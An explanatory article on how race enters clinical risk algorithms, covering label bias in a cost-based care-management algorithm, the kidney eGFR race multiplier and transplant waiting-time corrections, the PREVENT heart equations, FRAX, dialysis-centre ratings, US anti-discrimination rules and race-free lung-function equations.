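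*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested the idea on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74. They had joined a study of cancer disparities between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centres in the southeastern United States, and 69% of them were Black. In a survey, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of white participants reported a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer, and Black participants more often didn't know their family history. Yet 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of white participants developed the disease over the next ten years.

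The researchers built two models from the inputs of a government risk calculator, such as age, sex, past screening and smoking. One left race out, while the other included race and let the weight given to family history vary by race. An odds ratio is the factor by which something multiplies the odds of disease.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for a reported family history, white participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
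| The same, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Odds ratio for being Black, among those reporting no family history | none | 1.38 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| AUC, all participants | 0.606 | 0.613 |

Reported family history predicted cancer in white participants but had almost no predictive value for Black participants. In *Considering Race in Colon Cancer Prediction Reduces Disparities*, Pierson explains that a model without race has to treat family history as equally useful for everyone. That model underestimated risk for Black participants, so doctors using it to choose whom to screen would have chosen fewer of them.

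However, incomplete family histories explain only part of these results. The change in who gets flagged comes mostly from the odds ratio of 1.38, which raises the predicted risk of the 94% of Black participants who reported no family history. Suppose the survey missed half of the affected families among Black participants. About 6% of those reporting no history would then have one. That would raise the group's average risk by about 0.06 × 0.8, or 5%, far less than 38%. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care, so race is mostly standing in for those causes here.

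Missing reports can't easily explain the weak effect of family history in Black participants either. They raise the average risk of people who report no history, but they don't lower the risk of people who report one. The interaction term multiplied the odds ratio for family history by 0.56 in Black participants (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.87). Missing reports alone could produce even the upper limit of 0.87 only if nearly a fifth of the Black participants who reported no history had one. Some people may have reported the wrong kind of cancer, and chance may have contributed.

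The result held up when the researchers treated "don't know" answers differently, changed the definition of the outcome, and adjusted for education, income and insurance. They conclude that underreporting is an important contributor. Comparing the reports with the relatives' own medical records would show how much it contributes.

### Race as a rough guide to the quality of a record

Language and sex, as well as race, predict whether a record is complete. In New York, 15.1% of Spanish-speaking patients had a family history of cancer on file, compared with 31.1% of English speakers, a wider gap than between Black and white patients. In both cities, men's records were less complete than women's. A model that corrected only for race would leave these differences uncorrected.

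The right correction can also differ between hospitals. Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, studied software that searches the records of the same two health systems for patients who should see a genetics specialist. After the researchers adjusted for how much family history was on file, Hispanic patients were 17% more likely than white patients to meet the criteria in Utah and 19% less likely in New York. A model that learned in Utah to interpret Hispanic patients' records differently could therefore be wrong in New York, where its reliance on ethnicity would be a shortcut.

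Filling the gaps in the record avoids both problems. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared the medical records of 134,513 Americans with what they reported about their own health. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to afford it, compared with 41% of the rest.

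The researchers then trained a model to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes. It identified 66.4% of new cases among people with no trouble getting care, but only 58.2% among those who struggled to afford it. This gap remained even though the model already used race as an input. Adding an input for trouble getting care made little difference, but adding patients' self-reported illnesses raised the 58.2% to 69.4%. The sample had only about 310 new cases, so these percentages are imprecise, but the comparison favours improving poor records over adding a label for the people who have them.

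### When the outcome is the biased part

Race can correct a faulty input only if the model learns from an accurately recorded outcome. Zink and colleagues used cancer registries and death records as well as surveys to find out who developed cancer, so their model could learn that a blank family history meant different things in different groups. If the outcome a model learns to predict, called its label, understates illness in one group, the model will too. This problem, known as label bias, violates the welfare argument's assumption that the outcome is the disease itself.

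The best-known case is the algorithm that used health-care costs to measure medical need. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments, and many use commercial software that predicts next year's costs to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such product at an academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

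The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients, so an accurate prediction of their costs underestimated their needs. The score therefore satisfied sufficiency for cost but not for health.

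The researchers measured the effect on enrolment with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used illnesses from the year that the software was meant to predict. So the researchers also trained three models, all without race, that differed only in their label.

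| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illnesses instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost.

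The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with it on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. Congress asked a federal agency in 2020 to review the use of race in health-care algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. The resulting review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, found 58 relevant studies, 41 of which tested ways to reduce disparities without first measuring how the algorithms had affected them.

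### What adding race does to a biased label

Suppose that a health system spends d dollars less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. The most accurate prediction of spending is then

spending on an equally ill white patient − d × (probability that the patient is Black, given the model's inputs).

If race is an input, this probability is either 1 or 0, so the model reproduces the whole gap. With a d of $1,801, it scores the Black patient $1,801 lower. Without race, the other inputs might give a 60% chance that the Black patient is Black and a 10% chance that the white patient is. That would halve the gap to about $900. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar result for models that score applications from men and women: the bias a model learns from its label grows with how well the inputs predict the applicant's sex.

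Adding race to the hospital's software would probably have changed little, because its predictions already matched each group's costs. The bias had come in through other inputs, and past costs are an obvious candidate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One used every available input, and the other used only current health, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more Black patients and found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the researchers also removed the other inputs.

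They also proved that leaving out an input makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate when two conditions hold. The first is that the input's effect on the prediction is linear. The second is that, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, higher values of the input go with higher values of the label but lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse.

For example, suppose that 12% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group have a disease, and that clinics find every case in the second group. If clinics miss a tenth of the cases in the first group, the records show rates of 10.8% and 10%. A model with race still ranks the first group as higher risk, and its estimates are better than using the average of 10.4% for everyone. If clinics miss a quarter of the first group's cases, the records show 9% and 10%. A model with race now ranks the sicker group as healthier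 and underestimates its risk by 3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a model without race. Both problems arise when clinics miss more than a sixth of the first group's cases. A biased label is therefore not always a reason to leave race out, but the decision depends on how many cases are missing, which the records don't show.

### How to tell biased inputs from a biased label

To check a label, a developer needs a measure of the disease that doesn't depend on who received care. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give diabetes as an example. The NHANES survey tests participants' blood and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes. Comparing the answers with the blood tests in each group would show how many cases doctors had missed.

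Outside statistics can help, but they may have the same errors as the label. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, found that one well-known score predicted that 7% of white adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes over eight years. National surveillance figures were 5% and 8%, so the score had the groups in the wrong order. But the surveillance figures count only diagnosed cases, so if doctors miss more cases among Black adults, the true gap is wider. The count of chronic illnesses that replaced cost in the care-management study has the same weakness, because it also comes from diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by checking blood pressure and blood tests, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

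If measuring the true outcome for everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it in a smaller sample and using that to choose the inputs. If that is impossible too, a developer can simulate different rates of missed cases and see whether the choice of inputs changes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares how difficult each group's data are to learn under different labels. With 1,024 patients from the care-management data, the difficulty differed between Black and white high-risk patients under the cost labels, but there was no clear difference under the illness label. The tool can help a developer choose among the labels on file, but similar results in both groups don't prove that a label is right.

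To check an input, a developer needs a second source for the same fact, such as an interview with the patient or a relative's medical record. If family history predicts cancer equally well in both groups once the histories are verified and complete, incomplete records were the problem. If a difference remains, something else is causing it. Zink told the journalist Jyoti Madhusoodanan, in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, that race adjustment might be unnecessary where family history data are good. A developer should check the label first, because measuring how well an input predicts a disease requires a reliable record of who has it.

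## What happened when medicine removed race from its equations?

Since about 2020, American medicine has removed race from several of its best-known equations. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. But according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), 42 risk calculators still used race or ethnicity in March 2025.

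The kidney equation shows the effect of removing race most clearly, because researchers can check its estimates against a measurement that doesn't depend on who received care. They inject a substance that only the kidneys remove, calculate the filtration rate from how quickly it leaves the body, and compare that rate with the equation's estimate from creatinine.

### The multiplier for Black patients

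The first widely used American kidney equation, published in 1999, raised its estimate of kidney function by about a fifth if the patient was Black. Its 2009 successor multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, according to NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. This number came from a regression on data from ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. At the same measured filtration rate, age and sex, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average, so an equation fitted to everyone else would have underestimated their kidney function.

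The 1999 developers explained the difference in creatinine by writing that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception without evidence. The difference did appear in the data, but muscle may not be the reason for it. In 2021, researchers who followed a large group of American kidney patients adjusted for body composition and several other influences on creatinine, and the difference remained. French researchers had already found that a smaller multiplier suited Black Europeans. Race was therefore standing in for something nobody had identified, and the right correction varied from place to place.

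The multiplier mattered most for transplants. Americans begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor when they start dialysis, or earlier if they are on the list with an estimated rate of 20 or less. The multiplier raised Black patients' estimates by 15.9%, so they did not reach 20 until a non-Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex would have had an estimate of 20 / 1.159 = 17.3. If kidney function declined by 1.5 points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 took almost two years. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney, so patients who started accumulating it later usually got a transplant later.

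None of this shows that the multiplier was wrong. If Black patients with an estimate of 22 had a true filtration rate of 22, they qualified later because their kidneys were working better. The best evidence against the multiplier comes from patients whose kidneys were already failing. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* reports on Black patients with measured rates between 15 and 45, whose average was 31.8. The 2009 equation's estimates for them averaged 34.9 with the multiplier, which was 3.1 points too high, and 30.1 without it, which was 1.7 points too low.

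### The 2021 equation and its errors

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race. Over ten months, it considered 26 approaches and narrowed them to five, according to the American Society of Nephrology (2021). Some hospitals had already deleted the multiplier, giving Black patients the same estimate other patients would get. The task force instead recommended that every American laboratory adopt a new equation, which its developers had fitted to the old data without using race as a variable.

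Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tested these options on 4,050 people from other studies. The table shows the median error in each group.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
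| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Deleting the multiplier puts the whole error on Black patients, whereas refitting the equation without race spreads it over everyone. The regression uses logarithms, so the refitted equation gives roughly a weighted average of the two groups. With 31.5% of the sample Black, everyone's estimate is higher than it would be if the multiplier were simply deleted, by a factor of about 1.159^0.315 ≈ 1.05. Compared with the original equation, other patients' estimates rise by about 5% and Black patients' fall by about 10%. Inker and colleagues found that changing the share of Black participants in the data moved the error from one group to the other but did not change the difference between them.

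For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, the 2009 equation estimates a filtration rate of 21.5 if he is Black and 18.6 if he is not. The 2021 equation estimates 19.7 in both cases, so he now qualifies for the transplant list whatever his race.

The new equation is less fair than the 2009 equation by the standard of sufficiency, because a Black patient and a white patient with the same estimate now differ more in actual kidney function. Inker and colleagues accept that this could lead to systematic differences in care. They still consider the equation accurate enough for many decisions, since at least 85% of its estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured rate.

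Their figures are weak evidence about transplants, however, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test had a measured rate below 30, and most had healthy kidneys. The patients with failing kidneys are better evidence for that decision, and for them the equation was less accurate with the multiplier than without it. Some of the 3.7-point error may also come from differences in how the studies measured filtration. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for this, the old equation was right on average for Black participants and too low for the rest, and the gap between the two groups was still 3.2 points.

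How much each error matters depends on what the doctor does with the estimate. An estimate that is too high may delay diagnosis or referral. One that is too low may lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or the loss of a useful drug, such as metformin for diabetes, which doctors stop when the rate is below 30. Removing race changed the error for Black patients from overestimates to underestimates and increased overestimation for many other patients. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* cites a projection that diagnoses of chronic kidney disease would rise by 11% among Black adults and fall by 20% among everyone else.

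This trade-off is less attractive in Europe, where relatively few patients are Black. *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* notes that European laboratories already reported results from the 2009 equation without its race term, and that the 2021 equation is less accurate for people who aren't Black. The European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 version, according to *CYSTATIN C*. Switching to the 2021 equation would have removed the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from up to 29% of the patients described in *When equations disagree*.

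Adding a second blood marker avoids most of the trade-off. When Inker and colleagues combined creatinine with cystatin C, which depends much less on muscle, the equation without race was more accurate than equations using either marker alone, and its errors differed less between the groups. Over 90% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured rate. The obstacle is mainly practical. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that American health systems have adopted the new equations unevenly. At Cook County Health in Chicago, where 20% to 30% of patients pay for their own care, doctors had to weigh the price of the extra test. They also had to tell some patients, for the first time, that they had chronic kidney disease.

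### Giving back waiting time

A new equation couldn't restore the years of waiting time that patients on the transplant list had already lost. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American list, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that its board unanimously approved a correction in December 2022 for patients who were still waiting. The policy took effect on 5 January 2023, and transplant centres had a year to review their lists.

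A centre had to find an old blood test that gave a Black patient an estimate above 20 with race and 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then started from the date of that test. Lyden, Miller and colleagues note in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (2024) that OPTN's ban allowed any formula without race, and the choice can affect how much waiting time a patient gets. For the 50-year-old man in the example, a creatinine of 3.5 gives an estimate of 19.2 with the old race multiplier deleted but 20.4 with the 2021 equation. If his creatinine took a few months to climb from 3.5 to 3.6, he would get credit for those months under the first formula but not the second.

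Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues analysed 181,314 transplant candidates, about 31% of them Black, in a study summarised in HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. They gained 51,061 years in total, or a mean of about 2.4 years each, which is higher than the median because some patients gained far more than others.

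Many patients who may have lost waiting time did not get any back. Obayemi and colleagues followed the correction at a large Chicago centre, where the national list identified 274 Black patients as candidates for it. Of these, 109 received extra time, ranging from one month to 21 years. Another 104 had no usable blood test on file, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died. Across the country, 32% of Black candidates' listings had gained time within about a year, according to Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*. The share varied between centres. The transplant researcher Jesse Schold suggests that patients with better access to care also had more old test results to find, which would mean that patients with the worst access were the least able to prove they had lost time.

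OPTN's *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new listings | 29.3% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Share of kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% | 42.6% | 40.0% |
| Chance of a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing | 23.7% | 26.9% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
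| Deaths on the list per 100 patient-years | 5.14 | 4.27 | 6.35 | 5.17 |

Black patients also joined the list earlier. The share who joined before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%, and the share of Black recipients who got a kidney before dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%. If Black patients' share of transplants had stayed the same, they would have received about 980 fewer kidneys over the two later years.

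Not all of these changes are due to the new rules. The correction did not apply to Asian candidates, yet their chance of a transplant within a year rose by 3.3 percentage points, slightly more than Black candidates' 3.2. Deaths fell in every group, by about 17% among Black candidates and 19% among white candidates, and Li warns that the policy may not be the cause. The earlier period also included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic.

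The studies with closer comparisons do find an effect on transplants. Lyden and colleagues adjusted for candidates' age, diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis, and found that the transplant rate rose after January 2023 for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. They saw no difference in deaths. Khazanchi and colleagues looked for a sudden change when the policy began and found 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, and no significant change (0.6) among the rest. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that the rate rose for Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined after.

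After the initial jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. It fell at the same pace among everyone else, so the decline probably comes from something that affects the whole list, not from the policy's effect fading. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella offers another reason for the levelling off: the correction gave back lost waiting time only once, and getting onto the list remains the harder problem.

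Garimella also stresses that the gains did not harm other patients. White patients received 845 more transplants in the later period, which partly supports this. But total transplants grew by 11%, so other groups could have gained more without the correction. For any single kidney, moving one patient up the list moves another down. The correction is easier to defend as the repair of an unfair waiting list than as a change that disadvantaged nobody.

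### Heart disease: a new equation with new data

The 2013 American heart equations estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that this may have led doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. Removing race from these equations could therefore reduce Black patients' treatment, unlike in kidney care, where the race term had made them look healthier.

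The American Heart Association published a replacement called PREVENT in 2023. Its developers used the records of more than 6 million adults aged 30 to 79. They left out race, kept separate equations for women and men, and added a measure of kidney function to inputs such as blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking. PREVENT also predicts heart failure, which the older equations did not.

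Doctors can add the patient's zip code to PREVENT. The calculator converts it into an index of neighbourhood deprivation, based on census figures such as poverty, education, overcrowding and car ownership. The index replaces race with a social condition that might explain part of the gap, but it measures that condition only roughly, because everyone in the area gets the same value.

In a projection published in *JAMA* in 2024, researchers applied PREVENT to data from a national health survey. About 53% of the adults studied would move to a lower risk category and only 0.4% to a higher one. If doctors kept the existing thresholds, the number of people receiving or eligible for statins would fall by 14.3 million, and the number receiving or eligible for blood pressure drugs would fall by 2.6 million. They estimated that this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.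 The change would affect about twice as many men as women, and a larger share of Black adults than of white adults.

Removing race accounts for little of this, since only about 2% of statin decisions changed when Coots and colleagues averaged race out of the 2013 equations. PREVENT also lowers the estimates for white adults, because the older equations were based on people who joined studies between 1968 and 1990, when heart disease was more common. In another 2024 analysis, the average estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke fell from 8.0% to 4.3% overall, and from 10.9% to 5.1% among Black adults. The larger fall among Black adults could mean that the old race term exaggerated their risk, that PREVENT underestimates it, or both. To find out, researchers would have to compare PREVENT's predictions with what later happens to Black patients.

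The physician LaShyra Nolen suggests in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate". PREVENT may well be more accurate than the older equations, but its developers also changed the data, inputs and predicted outcomes when they removed race. The kidney equation is a better test of removing race because its developers kept the same data and form and changed nothing else. Its accuracy improved for some patients and worsened for others.

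The American guideline on high blood pressure adopted PREVENT in August 2025, and the guideline on cholesterol did so in March 2026. The blood pressure guideline also lowered the threshold for drug treatment. For people with mildly raised blood pressure and no heart disease, the previous guideline recommended drugs at a ten-year risk of 10% on the old equations, while the new one generally recommends them at 7.5% on PREVENT. The projection of 2.6 million fewer people assumed that the threshold would stay the same, so it doesn't describe this guideline's effect. A lower threshold can bring many people into treatment, but not necessarily the same people who would have been treated under the old equations.

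### Calculators that kept race

FRAX, the most widely used calculator of fracture risk, has four American versions, for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. If two women differ only in race, the Black woman's estimated risk is about 0.43 times the white woman's. If the white woman's estimated risk of a major fracture over ten years is 20%, she reaches a common American threshold for treatment, while the Black woman's estimate of about 8.6% falls below it.

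In 2024 a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research recommended a single set of American estimates for everyone. The developers of FRAX disagreed. They argued that fracture rates differ between racial groups, and that an average would overstate the risk for Black women and understate it for white women. Some Black women would then take drugs they don't need, and some white women would go without drugs that would help them. This welfare argument is stronger here than for statins because the gap between the groups is so large that race changes many more decisions.

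The developers' reply leaves open what the calculator should predict. Black women break fewer bones, but those who have a fracture are less likely to be treated for osteoporosis and more likely to die after a hip fracture. An accurate estimate of fracture risk doesn't measure how much harm the fracture does. A doctor could keep race in the estimate and lower the treatment threshold for patients who would suffer more from a fracture, although no standard rule does this.

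The Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept race when it revised its heart surgery models in 2018. These models predict a patient's risk of death and complications, and the society also uses them to compare hospitals. Race is associated with the results of surgery, though nobody knows why, and the society reasoned that leaving it out could distort comparisons between hospitals that treat different mixes of patients. Critics worry that if a calculator predicts a higher risk of death for Black patients, surgeons may steer some of them away from operations that would help them.

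### Rating a dialysis centre

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most Americans with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres by comparing the deaths at each centre with the number expected among patients like its own, adjusting for race. Suppose 19 patients at a centre die in a year. If the model predicts 17 deaths, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 19 / 17 = 1.12, and the centre looks worse than average. If the model predicts 20, the ratio is 0.95, and the same centre looks better than average.

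Black patients on dialysis die at a lower rate than white patients of the same age. A model that includes race therefore predicts fewer deaths at a centre with many Black patients, which holds that centre to a stricter standard. In July 2025 the government stopped collecting race and ethnicity on the form that centres complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure, so future ratings of centres may have to leave them out. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of how this could affect the ratings, based on data on 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020.

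Removing race and ethnicity moved 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients into a better category. Nearly 22% of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients also moved up, while about 15% of those with fewer disadvantaged patients moved down. The gap in ratings between the two kinds of centre nearly disappeared. Recalculating the ratings did not change how long patients lived, and Kalli Koukounas Green, who led the study, points out that patients might choose a centre for its better rating without knowing that only the model had changed. Medicare has not yet said how it will calculate the ratings without these data.

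Rating a centre requires a different use of race from predicting a patient's risk. A patient's doctor wants to know the risk, whatever its cause, but a rating should reflect only what the centre does. It should therefore adjust for differences that patients bring with them, such as age and other illnesses, but not for differences in how the centre treats them. Suppose Black patients at one centre died more often because the staff neglected them. Adjusting for race would raise the expected number of deaths, and the centre would look acceptable. In the same situation, including race would make a model that predicts an individual patient's death more accurate.

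Dialysis is harder to judge because the association is reversed, with Black patients surviving longer than white patients. One proposed explanation is that Black patients are less likely to get a transplant, so more of the healthier ones stay on dialysis and lower the death rate. If so, a rating that ignores race rewards centres for having healthier patients, some of whom are still on dialysis only because nobody referred them for a transplant. If Black patients instead survive longer because some centres care for them especially well, a rating that adjusts for race hides this. Comparing Black and white patients within the same centre, or publishing each group's results separately, could help to distinguish these explanations, but both require data that the government has stopped collecting.

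### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all American hospitals and many insurers. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this prohibition to decision tools (45 CFR 92.210). It defines such a tool broadly enough to include a paper chart as well as an AI system, as long as it supports clinical decisions. The rule has three parts:

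- An organisation must not discriminate through its use of these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use an input that measures any of these characteristics.
- For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the second and third duties. Whether an effort is reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and resources, and on whether it uses the tool as the developer intended. The duties apply to the hospital or insurer that uses a tool, so a hospital can't meet them just by buying the tool from a reputable company.

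The rule lists race and sex together and bans neither as an input. In its commentary, however, the department says that race will attract closer scrutiny than a variable such as age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose. By the same reasoning, a hospital could defend sex in a creatinine equation more easily than the old race multiplier, because it can explain what sex corrects for, while nobody had established the cause of the difference that the multiplier adjusted for.

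The duty to search covers only tools with inputs that *measure* a protected characteristic. A hospital that checked only lists of inputs would find FRAX and PREVENT, which uses sex and age, but could miss an image network that infers race from an X-ray, or the software that used health-care costs to measure need and had no race input. The general prohibition still applies to these tools, but it is harder to enforce when nobody has to look for them.

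Two decisions in 2025 narrowed the rule's reach. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that harm one group more than another without treating anyone differently on purpose. That makes federal action less likely against a tool without a race input, such as the cost software, than against one that openly treats races differently. In October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but left its other duties on race and sex in place. The rule therefore gives less protection than intended to transgender patients whose risk estimate is wrong whichever sex a clinic enters.

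## What does a race-free lung equation assume about the causes of the gap?

In its guidance on the 2024 rule, the Department of Health and Human Services singles out the race-based equations that doctors use to interpret breathing tests. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* that hospitals which kept using these equations after May 2025 may be breaking the rule.

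Researchers can check a kidney equation against a measured filtration rate, but they can't check a lung equation the same way. A lung equation predicts how much air a patient would blow out with healthy lungs, and the patients who need the test may have unhealthy ones. Choosing a lung equation, with or without race, therefore involves a judgment about why average lung volumes differ between racial groups.

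### From a breath to a score

In spirometry, the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine, which records the volume of air exhaled in the first second (FEV1) and in total (FVC). A low FEV1 relative to the FVC suggests obstructed airflow, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If the ratio is normal but either volume is low, the impairment is non-obstructive, which can have many causes, including stiff lungs and weak muscles.

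Tall people have larger lungs, and lung volumes shrink with age, so a volume in litres means little on its own. A reference equation gives the expected volume for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Doctors express the patient's result as a percentage of that volume or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it. The usual lower limit of normal is a z-score of −1.645, and 5% of healthy people fall below it.

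For decades, many equations also used race. PNHP, an American doctors' group, gives the example of a six-foot, 40-year-old man with an FEV1 of 3.5 litres. Under one common equation, this is 91% of the expected volume if he is Black, which is normal, and 78% if he is white, which is too low.

In an influential 1974 study, Rossiter and Weill found smaller lung volumes in Black asbestos workers than in white ones and proposed a correction factor of 1.132. They thought that social and economic causes "may be unimportant" because other studies kept finding a large gap. But studies would also keep finding a gap if Black workers were consistently poorer or breathed dirtier air. According to the National Academies' *Race in pulmonary function test interpretation*, most of the research behind the lower values for non-white groups did not examine socioeconomic status.

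In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, used data from more than 74,000 people to publish equations that gave separate expected lung volumes for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian patients, and an average for everyone else. In 2022 the group used the same data to produce a single equation, GLI-Global, which the main American and European lung societies now recommend for all patients.

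The researchers who built the race-free equation weighted the data so that each of the four groups counted equally. If a dataset had 800 people from one group and 200 from another, each member of the smaller group would count four times as much. People often call the equation "race-neutral", but *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that the term describes only how a doctor selects the equation. The equation is a composite of the race-specific ones.

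The new equation's weights also depend on the old racial labels. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that investigators at some sites assigned the same race to every participant, and that all the data for the Black category came from the United States. GLI's researchers maintain that the weights make little difference.

### The share of the gap that an average assigns to exposure

GLI-Global's developers describe it as making no assumption about how much social conditions affect the lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any averaged equation makes one implicitly. They begin by splitting each person's lung function into two parts:

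measured volume = ideal volume − loss from harmful exposures.

The exposures include pollution, dangerous work and other effects of social disadvantage. The gap between two groups then consists of a difference in ideal volumes and a difference in average losses. The share of the gap that comes from exposure, φ, is

φ = (average loss in the group − average loss in the reference group) / gap between the groups.

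If φ is 0, the whole gap is natural and a race-specific equation gives each group the right expected volume. If φ is 1, the whole gap comes from exposure, and Black patients should have the same expected volume as white patients. An averaged equation falls somewhere between, and its position gives the share that it implies:

implied φ = (averaged value − group's own value) / (reference group's value − group's own value).

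For example, suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for white patients and 3.4 litres for Black patients of the same age, sex and height, and the averaged equation gives 3.77 litres. The implied share is then 0.37 / 0.60, or about 62%. Using the equation amounts to assuming that harmful exposures reduced Black patients' lung volume by 0.37 litres more than white patients', and that the other 0.23 litres of the gap are natural.

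Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimated the share that GLI-Global implies using the FEV1 of 9,878 adults in the NHANES survey from 2007 to 2012. They shifted each minority group's expected volumes from that group's 2012 equation towards the one for white people, and found the point that best reproduced the GLI-Global scores. The implied share was 62% for Black adults, 39% for Asian adults and 13% for people of other or several races. Using percentages of the expected volume instead of z-scores changed these figures by less than two percentage points.

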